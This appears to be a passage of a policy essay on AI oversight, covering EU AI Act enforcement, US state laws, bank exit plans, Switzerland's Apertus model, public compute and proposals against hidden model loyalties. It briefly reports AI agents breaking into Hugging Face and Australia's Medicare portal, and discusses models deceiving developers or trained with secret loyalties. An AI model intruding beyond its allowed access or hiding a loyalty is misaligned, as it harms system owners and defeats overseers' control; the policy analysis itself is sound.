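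Fines are probably a more usable penalty than ordering a model off the market. If thousands of European hospitals and firms rely on the model, withdrawing it would hurt them before it hurt the provider.

The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Those with the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, so these customers no longer have to rely only on their contracts. A firm that sells scan-reading software could use the channel if its provider withheld documentation that the Act requires. The public and whistleblowers have separate channels.

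The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But it does not appear to have published an evaluation that relied on compelled access, so its most valuable power is still untested. The law also did not ensure that the EU would learn of incidents early. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

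Article 14 of the Act covers human supervision of individual "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit. The system's designer must build it so that a supervisor can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

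These provisions match the conditions for oversight fairly well on paper. But they don't require supervisors to be able to do the job without the AI or to practice it regularly, and they don't require a substitute for the system if a supervisor stops it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed supervision creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An employer could satisfy an inspector with a training certificate and a stop button while giving each reviewer 30 seconds per case. The rules would not have covered AccComp's depreciation program, because bookkeeping is not a high-risk use.

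Legislators have also postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as lifts. Some of the delay made sense, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Meanwhile, employers are buying such systems and staff are getting used to them. National enforcement is also behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

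### American laws and promises

The United States has no federal equivalent, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law gives outsiders access to documents but no right to test a model. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

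How a law defines an incident matters a lot. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count even if it happened in California.

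State laws may not last, because Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a federal framework that would override many of them and add national rules for frontier models. Companies would have a single set of duties. Whether the public gained would depend on how strong the federal rules were and how much money Congress gave the centre that would help apply them.

The federal government has otherwise relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. Under the executive order of 2 June, officials get at most 30 days with a new model before its release, and only if the company agrees. A centre with a $10 million budget can make only limited use of even a month's access.

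On 29 September about 20 executives and investors went to the White House, where the heads of the largest companies signed a commitment described as "morally binding". Görgen, a critic of the arrangement, reports that the commitment recommends internal controls, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said the committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. The Speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" but did not specify any.

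An outside auditor who reports to the board is better than none, and investors might well sue a board that ignored a serious warning. But an auditor who reported only to the board would tell the public less than METR already does.

### Exit plans for banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring fallbacks, though they didn't write their rules for AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its IT contracts, including the subcontractors behind its most important services. For those services, it also needs a tested exit plan and contracts that let the firm and its supervisors inspect the supplier.

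Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see shared dependencies that no single bank can, such as when forty banks with different AI suppliers all depend on the same cloud. In November 2025 they named the first 19 suppliers they considered critical to European finance, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare. On the day the supervisors published it, a fault at Cloudflare had taken OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots offline.

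Testing an exit plan means working out what happens in between. Suppose a bank's AI handles 10,000 loan applications a day, its staff can do 1,500 by hand, and installing another model takes ten working days. By then 85,000 applications are waiting. If the new system can process 12,000 a day, it clears the backlog by 2,000 a day, which takes more than eight weeks. A bank that had only checked that a second supplier existed would have missed this. (The figures are invented, and a real bank would also have to ask whether those staff could still judge a loan application.)

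This law places no such duty on hospitals or tax offices, although a patient waiting for a scan has more to lose than a customer waiting for a loan.

| Measure | Access | Competence | Authority | Fallback | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Supervisors must be able to interpret the system | Users must assign trained people | Supervisors can override or stop it | No | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
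| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents and the model itself | Only as far as the AI Office can hire | Corrections, fines, removal from the market | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California's frontier law | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No | Fines | No | Yes, since January 2026 |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release | No | None of its own | No | No |
| White House commitment of 29 September 2026 | For an auditor and the company's board | An outside auditor | None for the public | No | Only "morally" |
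| EU financial rules | Supplier registers and inspection rights | Partly, through testing | Supervisors can order a bank to stop using a supplier | Tested exit plans | Yes, since January 2025 |

### A public model from Switzerland

Governments could reduce their need for such powers by having their own model. The best-known attempt is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

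That openness has some value for oversight. Researchers can check whether Apertus's training data included a test's questions, and if the model gives bad advice about Swiss tenancy law, someone can search that data for possible sources of the error.

The model was cheap to train by commercial standards. Its developers estimated that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or roughly 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to $22 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and later improvements. The model is also cheap to run, because the larger version takes up 35 GB when stored at half a byte per parameter and fits on a single chip.

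Apertus was never close to the frontier. In its developers' tests of general knowledge, the larger version scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was already more than a year old. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, offers Apertus to business customers, but there is little public evidence of how many organisations rely on it. As a fallback, it could plausibly summarise letters or translate forms, but it would not help check what Mythos had found in a country's software.

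The most lasting benefit of Apertus may be the experience its engineers gained. A country with a few dozen engineers who have trained a large model from start to finish can staff an inspectorate without recruiting every inspector from OpenAI and Google. Nobody seems to have tracked where the Apertus team has gone since, so this benefit is only a hope.

### Public budgets and private compute

A bigger public model needs far more chips. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has about 10,800 suitable chips, Britain's Isambard-AI about 5,400 and Germany's Jupiter about 24,000, for a total of about 40,000. Scientists also need these machines for other work, such as climate modelling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The three public machines together come to about 2.4% of that, if each of their chips is counted as one H100.

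Public budgets are also small compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Anthropic's deal to rent one data centre from xAI is worth up to $15 billion a year. At that rate, the American centre's annual budget would pay for about six hours of the contract, and the British institute's for about two days. The $5 billion that the US government has pledged for AI in public research (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) would cover four months.

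Inspectors don't need to match AI companies' computing power, because testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. The UK institute's fastest successful run against the Zero Energy network used about $50 of computing. A $10 million budget is too small for the American centre mainly because it limits how many good people the centre can hire. But for a government that wants to train a frontier model, the gap in computing power is close to decisive.

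The European Commission's response is the Technological Sovereignty Package, published on 3 June, nine days before Fable 5 went offline. According to Nolan, the Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to attract €422 billion ($490 billion) over a decade for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Spread evenly, that is $49 billion a year, a little more than three times the size of Anthropic's contract with xAI. The sum is only a target, and the Commission has not settled where the money will come from. It says it will consult member states and the European Investment Bank.

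The package would change public purchasing less than its name suggests. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and any supplier could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European alternatives, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

The location of a data centre matters less than what runs in it. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, points out that hosting American services on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent access from being cut off. If American companies rent most of the new capacity, Europe will have paid for data centres without becoming less dependent. The council wants governments to reserve part of public computing power for frontier research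 and to use public purchasing to create demand for European models.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should be in this race. She would rather it built smaller, efficient models, and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost. She is probably right about most office work, but less likely to be right about cybersecurity, where defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

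### Selling internal models, and training them to obey the law

Cotra worries that one company could pull far ahead of the rest, and proposes two rules that would cost a government much less than a model of its own. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to have a different loyalty.

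The sales rule addresses a gap, since outsiders couldn't use the internal model that solved 3SUM. If companies had to sell any model they use themselves, a government could check one frontier model with another equally strong one, and no company could secretly use a much better model to get far ahead of its rivals.

As worded, though, the rule would let anyone buy, including people who want to attack hospitals. Anthropic restricts Mythos for that reason. The company would have to either release a dangerous model or stop using it, and people who want AI research to slow down might welcome a rule that forced companies to stop. A more workable version would require companies to sell to vetted buyers, including public inspectors and competitors, within about a month of serious internal use. Someone other than the company would have to vet the buyers.

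Companies could also comply in name only, by charging a price nobody would pay or by serving outsiders slowly while keeping the best chips for their own researchers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a rule that would help. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate among similar users in price, speed or quality, and its own products would count as users. The paper's main case is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool ran on Anthropic's models by default. Anthropic cut Windsurf off after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's executives said they didn't want to help their chief competitor, but the company also sold a programming tool that competed with Windsurf's.

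Even a perfect sales rule would leave the customer dependent, because the model would still run on the provider's machines and an order like the one in June would switch it off.

The rule about obeying the law is harder to assess, because the law often doesn't settle what a model should do. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance, a model trained only to obey the law would have done what the Pentagon wanted wherever no law addressed the issue. A model sold in 100 countries would also be subject to 100 legal systems, some of which make criticising the government a crime.

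The narrower part of the proposal seems stronger. Hardly anyone would defend a model's secret loyalty to a chief executive, and the controls against it are familiar from banking. Several people must approve a change to the training, and the system keeps a record that none of them can alter. These controls would make it much harder for one person to give a model a hidden loyalty, but they wouldn't prove that the finished model has none, since training doesn't always produce what its designers intended.

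Cotra notes that both of her rules need a third party to verify compliance. The Act contains neither rule. The AI Office could still demand the records under its existing powers, but its 36 evaluators might not have time to read them.

### Handing control to the state

Public capacity carries a danger, because a government that can inspect, stop and run the most capable models has the kind of power that people fear in the companies, as well as police and an army. The French council says the American approach has come to resemble the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control. In 2026 the US government cut off foreign users with 90 minutes' notice and pressed a supplier to drop its limits on surveillance. It also reportedly drew its own testing centre closer to the White House, and more money would not make the centre more independent.

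One response is for countries to pool their resources. After the June shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. No single government could then cut off the others, at least if each had its own copy of whatever the group produced. Britain has offered its institute's expertise to other countries and wants the G20, which it chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). One proposed principle is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. But Britain can share its staff and methods more easily than its access, which depends on the companies and, since June, on the US government. Countries that share a supercomputer also have to agree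 on who uses it, which would be slow in an emergency.

Courts can check some powers better than others. A company fined under the AI Act can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce the fine. But a judge has little time to block an order like the one in June, which took effect in 90 minutes.

Governments can also make inspectors more independent of ministers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This would make auditors independent of the companies. To be more independent of the government as well, the body would need leaders whom a president can't dismiss at will, multi-year funding, and a duty to publish. The American centre had none of these protections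 when its director was fired within days.

Dividing these powers among separate institutions also helps. Testing institutes are less dangerous when they can't order models off the market, and regulators when they don't run models. Public models with open weights, such as Switzerland's Apertus, concentrate the least power because the government can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.
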